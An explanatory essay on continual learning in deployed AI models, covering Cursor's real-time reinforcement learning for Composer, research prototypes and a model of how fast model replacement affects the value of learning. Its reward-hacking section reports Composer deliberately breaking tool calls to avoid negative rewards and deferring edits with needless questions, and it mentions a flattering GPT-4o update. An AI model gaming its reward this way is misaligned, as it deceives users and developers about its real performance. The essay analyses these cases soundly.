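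In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the deployed version of Composer and converts the users' reactions into rewards. A training program then adjusts all of the model's weights to make well-received behavior more likely. Cursor tests the new version and releases it if there are no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours, so Composer can change several times a day.

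The speed matters because a user's reaction to an edit is evidence about the version of the model that made it. If reactions reach the training program several updates late, they apply to an outdated version, and the program may keep correcting a habit after correction stops helping. Researchers call data from the current version *on-policy*. Even on-policy reactions are noisy, since a user may delete good code because the plan changed, so each update needs a large batch of them.

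Cursor measured the benefit on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which compares results from users given different versions. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give starting rates or margins of error, or say how many updates produced the improvement. If the 2.28% is a relative change and 80 of every 100 edits stayed before, about 82 would stay afterward. The gain is modest, but it was measured on people doing their own work, while most research on continual learning relies on benchmarks.

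The tests before each release are Cursor's main protection against forgetting. One of them, CursorBench, uses tasks taken from sessions by the company's own engineers. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, the median task requires changing 181 lines of code and comes with a description of only 390 characters, which makes it closer to a real request than the tasks in most public benchmarks. Still, a test can only catch damage to the abilities it covers. This is less of a problem for Cursor than for most developers, because few of its customers will mind if a coding model gets worse at writing poetry. The developer of a general chatbot would have to test far more abilities every five hours.

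### Reward hacking in live use

Composer also learned behavior that Cursor didn't want. Cursor originally discarded any training example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Because a discarded example could never earn a negative reward, Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail.

A hypothetical example shows why breaking calls could improve the model's score. Suppose success scores +1, failure scores −1, and a broken call scores nothing. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a real attempt scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so breaking the call scores better. The same is true whenever failure is more likely than success. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call scores −1, even an attempt that will probably fail scores better on average.

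The other case was harder to recognize as a fault, because in a single conversation Composer's questions would have looked polite. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so a reply with no code avoided any penalty for bad code. Composer began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wants it to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged further questions, and without a correction the rate of editing falls steeply. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize the editing rate.

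Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want working software and complain when they don't get it, so each hack becomes something like a bug report. The argument holds as long as the reward captures what users want. It is more convincing for code, which usually fails visibly when it is wrong, than for advice. For example, users liked the flattering GPT-4o update at first, so their approval hid the problem.

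Keeping training inside a simulation doesn't prevent reward hacking either. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes tasks in which Composer had to rebuild a feature missing from a program. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover a deleted function signature, the line that specifies a function's inputs and outputs. With live training, though, customers may encounter the unwanted behavior before the developer does.

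### What the loop taught, and to whom

Real-time RL pools feedback from all users, so Javed's complaint applies to it. When a programmer rejects an edit, that reaction is pooled with everyone else's and does little to teach Composer local knowledge, such as their firm's rules for naming files.

Jackson and colleagues said Cursor was exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organizations or kinds of work. The large batches are an obstacle. Suppose an update needs two billion tokens and each programmer's sessions produce five million a day. A firm with 20 programmers would need 20 days to produce enough tokens for one update. Jackson and colleagues also expect agents to work for hours before a user looks at the result. That would make feedback rarer, but each reaction would be more informative because the user would be judging finished work.

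It isn't clear how long Cursor kept using real-time RL. The technical report on Composer 2 describes reinforcement learning in simulated sessions, and in its account of training Composer 2.5, Cursor credits harder simulated tasks and a new kind of written feedback. In August 2026, Cursor still said on its Composer page that it shipped an improved version several times a day. That sentence reads like a summary of the March announcement, so it is weak evidence about Composer 2.5.

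By then the company was putting its effort into larger models. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, from July, describes a model built with SpaceXAI and trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including developers' interactions with agents. This is also pooled learning, but the improvements reach users with the next release rather than within hours. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August (Cursor, 2026). SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), from September, attributes that model's progress to a larger base model and longer reinforcement learning on harder tasks. Cursor's own accounts of Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.7 don't mention live updates. In November, the models menu on Cursor's *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software* page listed Grok but not Composer, although the company had promised in July to release more models of Composer's size.

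Whatever Composer 1.5's weights had learned from users also didn't carry over directly to Composer 2, because Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor used the same base for Composer 2.5. It could reuse the recorded sessions and corrected rewards, but only by training each new model on them. A company can therefore keep training on user data across models without carrying over the updated weights.

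### Learning from a single deployment

Cursor's method relies on many users. In *CLaaS* (continual learning as a service), Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) tried to update weights from the experience of a single deployed agent. Their system sits behind an ordinary chat interface, so a company could connect its existing agent by changing one line of code.

Some popular training algorithms need several attempts at the same task so that they can compare good attempts with bad ones, but a deployed agent gets only one attempt at each situation, such as a call from an angry customer. CLaaS makes up for this by storing recent experiences in a replay buffer and training on each of them more than once. It updates a LoRA adapter, the small set of added weights described earlier, and loads the new version while the agent keeps working. The experiment used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights.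 One H100 chip ran the model and another trained it.

Fallah and colleagues tested this on 100 scenarios. In each, the model had to follow several complex rules while a second model sent it a series of messages meant to make it break them. The attacker adapted as the defender improved, so an early fix might stop working. The scenarios came in five groups of 20, and after each group the researchers tested the model on all five. They compared three training algorithms with an agent that only kept past examples in its context window.

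| | Final success rate | Success on groups not yet met | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 27.2% | – | – |
| Past examples in context | 24.1% | 28.3% | 8.9 points |
| REINFORCE++ | 43.9% | 37.0% | 8.3 points |
| PPO | 49.0% | 37.6% | 5.4 points |
| Self-distillation | 75.2% | 61.2% | 4.2 points |

Forgetting here is the average drop from the model's best score on an earlier group to its final score on that group. REINFORCE++ and PPO learn from a numerical score for each attempt. Self-distillation can also use written feedback. The model acts as its own teacher after reading the feedback, and training adjusts the weights so that the model would respond the same way without it.

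Cursor used a similar technique before releasing Composer 2.5. If the model called a tool that didn't exist, a low score at the end of a session with hundreds of tool calls did little to identify the mistake. Cursor instead inserted a hint listing the available tools where the mistake occurred, recorded how the hint changed the model's choices, and trained the model to make those choices without it. Patel complained that he couldn't give a model lasting feedback. Self-distillation can turn a sentence of feedback into a change in the model's weights, but Cursor wrote its hints for training sessions rather than taking them from customers' remarks.

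Written feedback may also explain how CLaaS learned so much from 100 scenarios when Cursor needs billions of tokens. A developer can learn from a rejected edit only that a user was unhappy, possibly for reasons unrelated to the code. In Fallah and colleagues' test, a program checked whether the model had followed the rules. A business with a similarly reliable check could probably train on far less experience than one that has only its users' reactions.

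Reusing experience also has limits. With REINFORCE++, keeping experiences in the buffer longer improved performance up to 25 updates, but training became unstable at 50, whereas self-distillation remained stable. The instability arose because the model had changed too much since it produced the experiences, a problem Cursor avoids by working quickly.

The averages come from nine runs, more than in many experiments in this field. But Fallah and colleagues measured only whether the model forgot earlier scenarios of the same kind, not whether a model that became better at resisting manipulation became worse at arithmetic or programming. Their comparison also somewhat favors weight updates, because the alternative was a collection of past examples rather than well-organized notes.

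### Changing only the relevant weights

A LoRA adapter affects the model's response to every request, even those unrelated to the new lesson. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Jessy Lin and colleagues (2025) tried to confine each lesson to the weights relevant to it.

The method needs a model with a memory layer, a large table of slots that each contain some of the model's weights. Each token activates only a few slots. When the model receives new material, the program counts how often the material activates each slot and compares this with how often ordinary training text does. It changes only the slots that the new material activates unusually often, and leaves alone those that almost every English sentence activates, since they probably support general language.

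Lin and colleagues taught new facts to a model with about 1.3 billion weights, then measured how well it still answered questions from a separate general-knowledge test. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights cut its score by 89%, and LoRA cut it by 71%. Sparse memory finetuning cut it by only 11% while teaching the model the new facts equally well.

The losses under the first two methods show how bad forgetting can still be when a developer trains a small model on a narrow set of facts without precautions. They also suggest that LoRA's protection depends heavily on how the model is trained. But notes already work well for facts. A skill such as judging which video clips are dull may involve memory slots that many other skills also use, in which case the memory-layer method could not both learn the skill fully and protect the others. The developer would also have to build the memory layer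 into the model before a customer could use it.

### Networks that update as they read

Google's Titans takes the idea of separate memory further. Next to a main model whose weights stay fixed, it runs a small network that changes its own weights as it reads. Chang, in *Continual Learning and Memory (1)*, explains the mechanism using the keys and values that an ordinary transformer stores for each token. The memory network M receives a key k and tries to produce the value v that belongs with it. Its error, which the researchers treat as a measure of surprise, is

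surprise = (M(k) − v)²

After each error, the system adjusts M in the direction that would have reduced the error. Suppose M is a single weight, currently 1, that the network multiplies by the key, so a key of 2 produces 2. If the right value was 2.2, a learning rate of 0.05 raises the weight by 0.04. If the right value was 8, the weight rises by 1.2, 30 times as much, because the error was 30 times as large. Surprising inputs therefore change M more. The full design also lets the effects of old updates fade, which makes room for new ones.

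The developer trains the rest of the model before release to use this changing memory well, and only the memory changes afterward. The Titans paper tested models of up to 760 million weights and reported better results than ordinary transformers on finding information in very long texts, including some of more than two million tokens.

End-to-end test-time training, which a different group published in December 2025, trains its memory to predict the next token, the task the whole model was trained on, instead of using a separate error measure. It reuses some of a transformer's existing layers as the memory, so it needs no new kind of network. Chang notes that both methods update their memories after blocks of text, because updating after every token would make training slow, and use ordinary attention within each block so that the model still has detailed access to recent text.

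Tandon and colleagues tested the end-to-end method on models of up to 3 billion weights. As the text got longer, the method's predictions improved about as much as those of a transformer that could look back at the whole text. But it was much worse than the transformer at retrieving one exact detail hidden in a long text. A memory of fixed size has to compress, and this one kept what helps predict most of the text and lost much of the rest. For an agent, the lost detail might be the pharmacy's closing time, so this kind of memory would work better alongside written notes than in place of them.

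Both methods treat continual learning as reading one very long text. To carry what the model learned into the next session, the product would have to save the changed weights and reload them for the same customer. Each customer would then have a partly separate model, with some of the serving costs of running separate models.

A more recent Google design, Nested Learning, updates different layers of a network at different speeds. Fast layers can adopt new information immediately, while slow layers stay stable to preserve what the network has already learned. Transformer reports that HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks. HOPE had between 760 million and 1.3 billion weights, depending on the version, so even the largest was about 800 times smaller than Composer 2. The roboticist Chris Paxton considered it far from useful for anything beyond toy tasks.

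### Is forgetting still the main problem?

Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning wasn't a breakthrough. He said the idea already existed and probably just made the model forget a little less. Liu thinks a system that learned as people do would collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and add new knowledge without overwriting the old. People still prepared HOPE's data, and Google's benchmarks didn't test whether it could acquire a new skill in a real setting. Liu also warned that when several parts of a network learn at once, it is hard to tell which part caused a mistake. Ali Behrouz, Nested Learning's lead author, also doubted that the method was enough.

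*What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay by a researcher in the field, argues that scale and pretraining have already reduced forgetting, the problem these designs set out to solve. The stages of a language model's training use very different material, and if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before, the process would not produce a usable chatbot. For decades, researchers studied forgetting in small networks, some with only a few layers. In a wider network, the adjustments for two different tasks tend to fall on different weights, so learning one task disturbs the other less. Pretrained models also forget less than models trained from scratch, and this advantage grows with model size.

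Networks may also forget less than their test scores suggest. In several studies, networks that could no longer do an old task still held much of the relevant information in their earlier layers. Retraining only the final layers, which turn that information into answers, restored the ability fairly easily.

The evidence on size is mixed, though. Fallah and colleagues cite research on language models of roughly 1 to 7 billion weights in which the larger models forgot more, possibly because they scored higher at the start and so had more to lose. Neither finding is much evidence about a model with a trillion weights.

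Composer 2's reinforcement learning could adjust all 1.04 trillion weights, but the changes from one training step compress to a few gigabytes. At one byte per weight, the whole model would be 1,040 gigabytes, so a five-gigabyte change would be about half a percent of it. This fits other research cited by Fallah and colleagues, which suggests that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than other training because it changes few weights and keeps the model's behavior close to what it was. The measurement is only a hint, because it comes from simulated sessions and the size of a weight change is a rough guide to its effect on behavior.

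A few successful training stages also don't guarantee that a model can be updated constantly without damage. Developers choose the order of those stages and can mix in old material. A loop that ran every five hours would make about 1,750 updates in a year, using whatever data users supplied. If each update reduced some untested ability by 0.01% of its current level and nothing restored it, the model would lose about 16% of that ability by the end of the year, though each loss would be too small to show up in a test. Starting again from a new base model every few months, as Cursor did with Composer 2, would limit the accumulated loss.

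Constant training can cause another problem, loss of plasticity, in which earlier learning makes a network worse at learning anything new. Standard techniques, such as penalizing large weights, reduce the problem but may not eliminate it.

Liu and the essay hold opposite views on how serious forgetting is, but they agree that eliminating it would not be enough. According to the essay, the largest remaining weakness is in cumulative learning. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, while language models don't reliably benefit in this way from what they have learned. Two experiments that updated weights showed small signs of this benefit. The best version of CLaaS succeeded on 61.2% of scenarios from groups it hadn't encountered, and the trained agent in *Continual-ARC* did better on puzzles with new rules, where notes had not helped. In both experiments,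 the new tasks closely resembled the old ones.

### Separate weights for each user

Business customers can already get their own weights from a leading developer. Google's Vertex AI, for example, lets companies adapt Gemini models with LoRA. The customer assembles a dataset and orders a training run, and the weights then stay fixed until the next run. The model is customized before use and doesn't learn from each day's work.

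It is unclear whether any leading developer was using ordinary use to update weights separately for each user by December 2026. Transformer reported in January that the weights of frontier models were frozen after deployment. Cursor updated Composer's weights from use, but all users shared the same weights, and in March it was still only exploring versions for single organizations. CLaaS is a prototype that runs on a small model.

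*What are the real problems of continual learning?* attributes the limited use of continual learning mostly to practical obstacles, including the expense and technical difficulty of updating weights often or differently for different users. According to the essay, such updates should become easier as smaller models reach the performance that used to require large ones. A developer could then afford to keep and retrain many more copies, but would still need good enough feedback to train each one and tests cheap enough to run on all of them.

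## Does fast replacement remove the advantage of learning?

Even if a developer had good enough feedback and cheap enough tests to train separate weights for every customer, each agent would still need time to learn its job, and leading developers now release a new model about every two months. Few firms would spend much on training an employee who would leave after eight weeks. Animals face a similar limit, because they have to learn something and then benefit from it within one lifetime.

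### When animals benefit from learning

In 1991 the biologist David Stephens concluded that learning is an advantage when conditions change between generations but stay regular within one, as *On the Evolution of Learning* recounts. For example, if blue flowers hold the most nectar one summer and yellow flowers the next, a bee born with a fixed taste for blue goes hungry the second summer, while a bee that samples a few flowers first does well in both. Learning has no advantage when the same behavior works best in every generation, because instinct can supply that behavior without the drawbacks of learning, or when conditions are so erratic that the past gives no information about the future.

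Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, wrote that biologists still had few hard facts about how learning evolves. Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009), in *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, described breeding fruit flies for 30 generations while varying how reliable a fly's experience was and how fixed the best action was. The combination of the two determined whether the flies evolved to learn.

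For AI models, differences between customers correspond to differences between generations. One hospital's pharmacy closes early on Fridays and another's doesn't, so a developer can't build the right closing time into a model that serves both. But each pharmacy's hours stay the same long enough to be worth learning. Local knowledge therefore meets Stephens's condition, as long as the agent stays in the job long enough to use it.

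### How long a model lasts

The table shows how often two leading developers replaced their main models. Claude's 2026 launch dates are one year before the earliest retirement dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, because the gap is exactly one year for the models whose launch dates are known from elsewhere. Claude's 2025 dates come from the models' version names and can be a few weeks earlier than the public release. OpenAI's 2025 dates also come from version names, as listed by OpenAI. Its 2026 dates up to July are when outside developers got access, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, and the September dates come from Last Week in AI (2026), *Last Week in AI #345*.

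| Model line | Releases | Days between them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus, 2025 | 4 (May 14), 4.1 (Aug 5), 4.5 (Nov 1) | 83, 88 |
| Claude Opus, 2026 | 4.6 (Feb 5), 4.7 (Apr 16), 4.8 (May 28), 5 (Jul 24), 5.5 (Sep 22) | 70, 42, 57, 60 |
| Claude Fable, 2026 | 5 (Jun 9), 5.1 (Sep 1), 5.2 (Nov 9) | 84, 69 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | o3 (Apr 16), GPT-5 (Aug 7), GPT-5.1 (Nov 13) | 113, 98 |
| OpenAI, 2026 | GPT-5.4 (Mar 5), GPT-5.5 (Apr 24), GPT-5.6 (Jul 9), GPT-6 Sol (Sep 22), GPT-6.1 Sol (Sep 29) | 50, 76, 75, 7 |

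The average interval between Opus releases fell from about 86 days to 57. OpenAI's fell from about 105 days to 52, or to 67 without the one-week gap in September. The table leaves out GPT-5.2 and the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, which came between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, so OpenAI's pace had already picked up by the winter. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*). Two months is a reasonable estimate of the average interval in 2026.

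Customers don't have to switch on release day, because the old model stays available for months afterward. Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 each lasted 12 to 14 months, counting from the date in their names, and GPT-5 will have lasted 16 months when OpenAI shuts it down on December 11, 2026. A customer can therefore replace its model about every two months to keep up with the best one available, or about once a year if it switches only when its model is shut down.

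### What a short life costs a learner

A small model shows how much the choice matters. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate of what any product gains.

Two agents start out equally good at a customer's work, and only one of them learns on the job. Complete local knowledge would let the learner get A more tasks right out of every 100. It picks up this knowledge quickly at first and then more slowly, at a rate λ, so that after t months its lead is

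A(1 − e^(−λt))

With A = 20 and 1/λ = 3 months, the lead is 5.7 points after one month, 12.6 after three and 19.6 after a year. Learning also has a running cost, c, for extra computation and the time people spend correcting the agent. In this example, c is assumed to be worth 8 points.

The customer replaces the model every T months. If replacement wipes out everything the agent learned, its average lead over the period is

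A[1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT)]

With yearly replacement, this comes to 15.1 points, well above the 8-point penalty. When T is two months, it comes to only 5.4 because the agent spends most of its time with little experience. The customer would then do better with the agent that doesn't learn. The learner breaks even when T is about 3.4 months. By these numbers, replacement intervals in 2025 were close to the break-even point, and most in 2026 were well below it.

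Simulated animals show the same pattern. *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments* (Kozielska and Weissing, 2024) simulates animals that each use a tiny neural network to judge food. An animal could spend the first part of its life adjusting some of the network's weights, but couldn't forage while doing so. Its offspring inherited the weights it was born with, not the adjusted ones. When the food changed every generation, animals that lived for 500 time steps typically evolved to spend about 17 of them learning. Learning was less likely to evolve in animals that lived for only 50 steps, since 17 steps would take up a third of their lives. It was especially unlikely where the food changed slowly enough for inherited behavior to keep up.

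A customer with a trained agent could try to avoid the problem by skipping upgrades. Suppose a new model comes out every two months and each is g points better at the customer's work than the last. A customer who keeps one model for a year starts with the newest model and ends five releases behind. On average it is 2.5 releases behind, so it gives up 2.5g points. Its agent's average lead is 15.1 points, or 7.1 after subtracting the cost of 8. Keeping the trained agent for the year therefore beats upgrading every time without learning only if each release adds less than about 2.8 points.

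Some customers hold on to trained weights. In February 2026, Microsoft extended support for fine-tuning two versions of GPT-4o, then about a year and a half old. davevoutila (2026) wrote in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, on Microsoft's Foundry blog, that hundreds of customers had run trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of these models. These customers had trained their models in advance, not from daily use, but they had the same reason to put off an upgrade. Something similar can happen in evolution. In the model in *The coevolution of lifespan and reversible plasticity*, the ability to adjust during life selects for longer life. So T, which the illustration treats as fixed, depends partly on whether the agent learns.

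### What the next model can inherit

The calculation so far assumes that replacement destroys everything the agent learned. This is nearly true for weights that a customer has trained on one base model. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models on the same schedule as their base models. In *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?* (2026), a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer asked about a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano that OpenAI planned to remove in October 2026. A reply confirmed the date and added that customers couldn't at the time fine-tune the recommended substitute, GPT-5 nano. Two months later, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 nano would shut down on December 11, seven weeks after GPT-4.1 nano.

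OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. It stopped taking new customers in May 2026, and existing customers can't start new training jobs after January 6, 2027. In another forum thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a developer asked whether the money and computation spent on a fine-tuned model would be wasted when its base model was retired.

Text is easier to move to a new model. OpenAI scheduled a feature for storing reusable prompts to shut down on November 30, 2026, and advised customers to move the text into their own code. In the same year, it also added support for skill files and let developers choose where to store an agent's memories. A customer who keeps such files can give them to any later model.

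To include inheritance in the illustration, let a share h of the agent's knowledge survive each replacement. After several replacements, every new model starts with about the same stock of knowledge, K. During its T months in service the stock grows to A − (A − K)e^(−λT), and the next model inherits a share h of that. Since the next model must also start with K,

K = hA(1 − e^(−λT)) / (1 − he^(−λT))

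and the average gain is

A − (A − K)(1 − e^(−λT))/(λT)

With h = 0.9 and a new model every two months, the average gain after a few generations is 17.3 points instead of 5.4. The first model has nothing to inherit and gains 5.4 points, the second gains 11.8, and the third gains 14.7. The customer recovers the cost of learning after two models, or four months.

| Months between models | Nothing survives | Half survives | 90% survives |
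|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 6.7 | 15.2 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 10.2 | 17.3 |
| 6 | 11.4 | 15.4 | 19.0 |
| 12 | 15.1 | 17.5 | 19.5 |

Frequent replacement lowers the gain in every column because each handover loses some of what the agent has learned, but it lowers the gain far more when nothing carries over. Compared with passing on nothing, passing on 90% of that learning adds 4.4 points if the customer changes models once a year and 11.9 if it changes every two months. Short intervals therefore favor learning that a successor can use, such as notes, over weights tied to one base model.

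In the long run, a new model with h = 0.9 starts with 16.3 points of local knowledge, while a model that starts from nothing has only 9.7 at the end of its two months. Mullon and Lehmann (2017) describe a similar effect in human culture, where people acquire skills from others that they could never work out alone in one lifetime.

A survival rate of 90% may be too high for notes. The banking experiment by Tablan and colleagues gives a rough check. Mistral Large's rules raised its own success rate by 10.6 percentage points and raised that of Sonnet 5, another company's model, by 6.6 points, so about 60% of the benefit survived the transfer. Two models from the same developer might understand each other's notes better, but the experiment didn't test this. If 60% of the benefit survives each replacement (h = 0.6) and a new model arrives every two months, the average gain would be 11.6 points,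 still above the cost of 8. The learner breaks even if about 31% of the benefit survives.

### If the costs differ

The illustration sets the cost of learning at 8 points, whether the agent writes notes or trains its weights. But each time the base model changes, a customer who trains weights must also pay for a new training run and for testing the result. Suppose this extra cost equals 10 points for one month. It adds about 0.8 points to the average cost if the base model is replaced after a year, and 5 points if it is replaced after two months.

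The customer can save the records of its agent's work and train each new model on them, which preserves knowledge that would otherwise be lost with the old weights. If retraining restored 90% of it, the customer would gain 17.3 points, and subtracting 13 for the retraining would leave a net benefit of 4.3. With notes that survived at the same rate, the net benefit would be 9.3. Frequent releases therefore make trained weights less attractive but don't rule them out. Much depends on how long retraining takes, since the customer runs one model behind in the meantime, as Mowshowitz pointed out.

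Cheaper retraining would narrow the difference between short-lived and long-lived models. *The importance of life history and population regulation for the evolution of social learning* simulated animals and found that short lives favored copying others over learning for oneself, but only because learning for oneself carried a larger penalty. With that penalty at 1% instead of 5%, lifespan had little effect on how much the animals copied.

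Notes may also hold less than weights can. In the experiments on frozen agents, notes worked well for facts about a workplace but poorly for skills that carry over to unfamiliar problems. Suppose notes can capture only 12 of the 20 points, while weights can capture all 20 but lose everything at replacement. If the model is replaced every two months, notes gain 10.4 points and weights gain 5.4. The two are about equal with replacement every six months, and with yearly replacement notes gain 11.7 and weights 15.1. A business that depends on skills that are hard to write down therefore has more reason than others to keep an old model or pay for retraining.

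### If the notes are wrong

So far every surviving note has been correct and the successor has understood it. But real notes go out of date, and in two of the earlier experiments a misapplied lesson left an agent worse off than it would have been without one.

Suppose a share m of the notes is wrong or misapplied, and each of these subtracts as many points as a good note adds. The gain of 17.3 points then becomes 17.3(1 − 2m), which is 13.8 points when m is 10%. When m reaches about 27%, the learner no longer covers its cost.

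Inheritance makes this problem worse, since it preserves mistakes as well as knowledge. If each successor keeps 90% of what it receives and a new one arrives every two months, 53% of the material from a year ago is still there. Some of it will describe managers who have left and software the firm no longer uses. An agent that starts from nothing doesn't have those errors. For animals, *A case for environmental statistics of early-life effects* explains that early experience is worth less when conditions change within a lifetime, and that recent evidence should then often count for more than old evidence. An agent's notes would similarly need dates, and the agent would need to be good at replacing old entries, which is harder than adding new ones. The 50-day memory example assumes that each successor tidies the notes it inherits, but removing the right entries matters as much as making the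 notes shorter.

A new model may also respond differently to the same instructions. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through both the old and the new model before switching, and Anthropic recommends thorough testing well before a model retires. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, and Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for a public one. A customer who switches to every new release immediately has to do this testing about six times a year, and has more to test if each new model inherits a long file of notes.

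### If the next model needs less teaching

The value of local knowledge, A, stays at 20 points in the illustration however good the new models get, which is unrealistic for some of what an agent learns. A lesson about a common accounting program is useful to thousands of firms, so the developer can train it into the next release, and the agent that learned it early loses its lead. If half of the 20 points were of this kind and the developer soon caught up, A would fall to 10. The gain would then be 8.6 points with 90% inheritance, barely above the cost, and 2.7 without inheritance. With a new model every two months, learning breaks even when A is about 9.3 points if it survives replacement, and almost 30 if it doesn't.

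The developer can't remove all of A this way, because some of it, like the pharmacy's closing time, is specific to one customer. Patel and his critics disagree mainly about how much of a typical job consists of such knowledge, and none of the experiments measured this.

Better models may also learn faster. If an agent needed one month instead of three to learn the same share of the local knowledge, it would gain 11.4 points in a two-month life even if nothing it learned survived replacement, and it would break even if a new model replaced it about every five weeks. Short lives can encourage faster learning. In the simulations in *Need for speed* (Liedtke and Fromhage, 2019), animals invested most in learning quickly when their lives were just long enough to master a difficult food and make the effort worthwhile. They invested less when they lived longer, because a slow learner still had time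 to catch up.

A new agent that could read a company's files and past conversations when it started would have little need for its predecessor's notes, except for anything the files and conversations left out. The company would still want to keep those records, including people's corrections, because every new model would relearn the job from them.

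## Do customers and investors reward adaptation?

An agent that remembers its job may be worth more to customers, but competition favors it only if they choose it, stay with it or pay more for it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all gained memory between 2024 and 2026. It is harder to establish whether this happened because of customers' choices.

### How memory became a standard feature

OpenAI started testing memory with a small share of ChatGPT's users in February 2024. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) gives the example of a coffee shop owner who mentions the shop once and doesn't have to explain it again when asking for help with a social media post. The feature didn't change the model's weights. Willison (2024), in a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's, explained that the model had a tool for saving short notes, which the system added to the start of every later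 conversation.

The dates below come from OpenAI's announcement and its later updates, OpenAI's *Dreaming*, and Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026).

| Date | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Feb–Apr 2024 | Test, then launch, of saved memories | |
| Sept 2024 | Free users get saved memories | |
| Apr 2025 | Subscribers' memory starts to draw on all past chats | |
| June 2025 | Free users get a lighter version, based on recent chats | |
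| Aug 2025 | | Some subscribers can ask Claude to search past chats |
| Sept–Oct 2025 | | Memory for business plans, then for individual subscribers |
| Mar 2026 | | Memory for free users |
| June 2026 | New memory system, for US subscribers first | |
| July 2026 | | Claude updates its memory during chats instead of once a day |
| Aug 2026 | | Chat and Cowork, an agent for office tasks, share one memory |

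Google's Gemini had a memory feature by October 2025, when Neowin's *Anthropic's Claude finally gets memory, catching up to ChatGPT and Gemini* (2025) reported that Claude was getting one.

Agents for coding and office work also keep procedures in files, such as Claude Code's CLAUDE.md. In October 2025 Anthropic added skills, which teach Claude repeatable workflows, and in December it published the format as an open standard so other companies' AI systems could use the same files. OpenAI added support for skill files to its coding agent, Codex, the same month. By September 2026, Anthropic was offering large companies automatic reports on how a team used Claude, including which repeated patterns were worth turning into shared skills.

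A count of skill files would mix skills learned from use with ready-made ones. If an agent or its users write a new skill after losing a sale, the agent has learned something from use. The 37 ready-made sales skills that came with Anthropic's Salesforce plugin aren't evidence of learning, because a customer installs them much like any other software.

### Separating selection from redesign

Products can become more adaptive on average because customers move to the more adaptive ones, or because developers improve the products they already sell. The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price devised for biological evolution, measures how much each contributes:

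change in average = Σ(s′ − s)z + Σs′(z′ − z)

Here s and s′ are a product's market shares before and after the change, and z and z′ are its adaptivity scores before and after. The symbol Σ means a sum over all products. The sum on the left is the effect of selection, and the sum on the right is the effect of redesign.

If two products score 2 and 6 and each has half the market, the average score is 4. Some customers then move to the better learner, and the shares become 40% and 60%. The average rises to 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 6 = 4.4, although neither product has changed. Both makers then improve their products by 2 points, which raises the average to 6.4. Selection accounts for 0.4 points of the total 2.4-point rise, or one sixth, and redesign accounts for the other 2.

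Even the 0.4 might be unrelated to learning, since the equation also includes customers who switched because the product that scores 6 was cheaper.

Copying can also make selection look unimportant when competition is fierce. Suppose two products score 2 and 6 and have equal market shares, so the average score, weighted by share, is 4. Customers switch until the weaker product's share falls to 40%, which raises the average to 4.4. If its maker then copies the rival and reaches 6, the average rises to 6, and selection accounts for only 0.4 of the 2-point rise. Because both products now score the same, selection can't raise the average further, however much customers value learning.

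But the maker copied its rival because it was losing customers. This counts as redesign in the equation, which measures where a change happened but not why. If the maker would not have changed its product unless customers could go elsewhere, then competition caused the improvement.

Memory may have spread this way. In October 2025, Axios' *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* (2025) noted that ChatGPT offered long-term memory even on its free tier, while Claude offered it only to subscribers. Anthropic extended it to free users a little over four months later. But Claude's memory launched about 19 months after ChatGPT first tested the feature, which doesn't suggest urgent pressure. Even a company with no rivals might want its chatbot to remember people.

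To apply the equation to the real market, we would need scores for rival products on the same test. OpenAI has published scores for ChatGPT. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, ChatGPT's factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and its adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. These large gains happened within one product, so they count as redesign. Without comparable scores for Claude and Gemini over the same period, we can't calculate how much selection added.

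### Paying, staying and switching

OpenAI and Anthropic have both used memory to make subscriptions more attractive. Claude's subscribers had it months before free users did, and OpenAI gave its 2025 and 2026 improvements to subscribers first. But subscribers also get more usage and better models, and neither company sells memory separately, so we can't infer from subscription sales what people would pay for memory alone. Both companies later made at least a basic version free, which suggests they may value memory more as a way to attract and keep users than as something to charge for.

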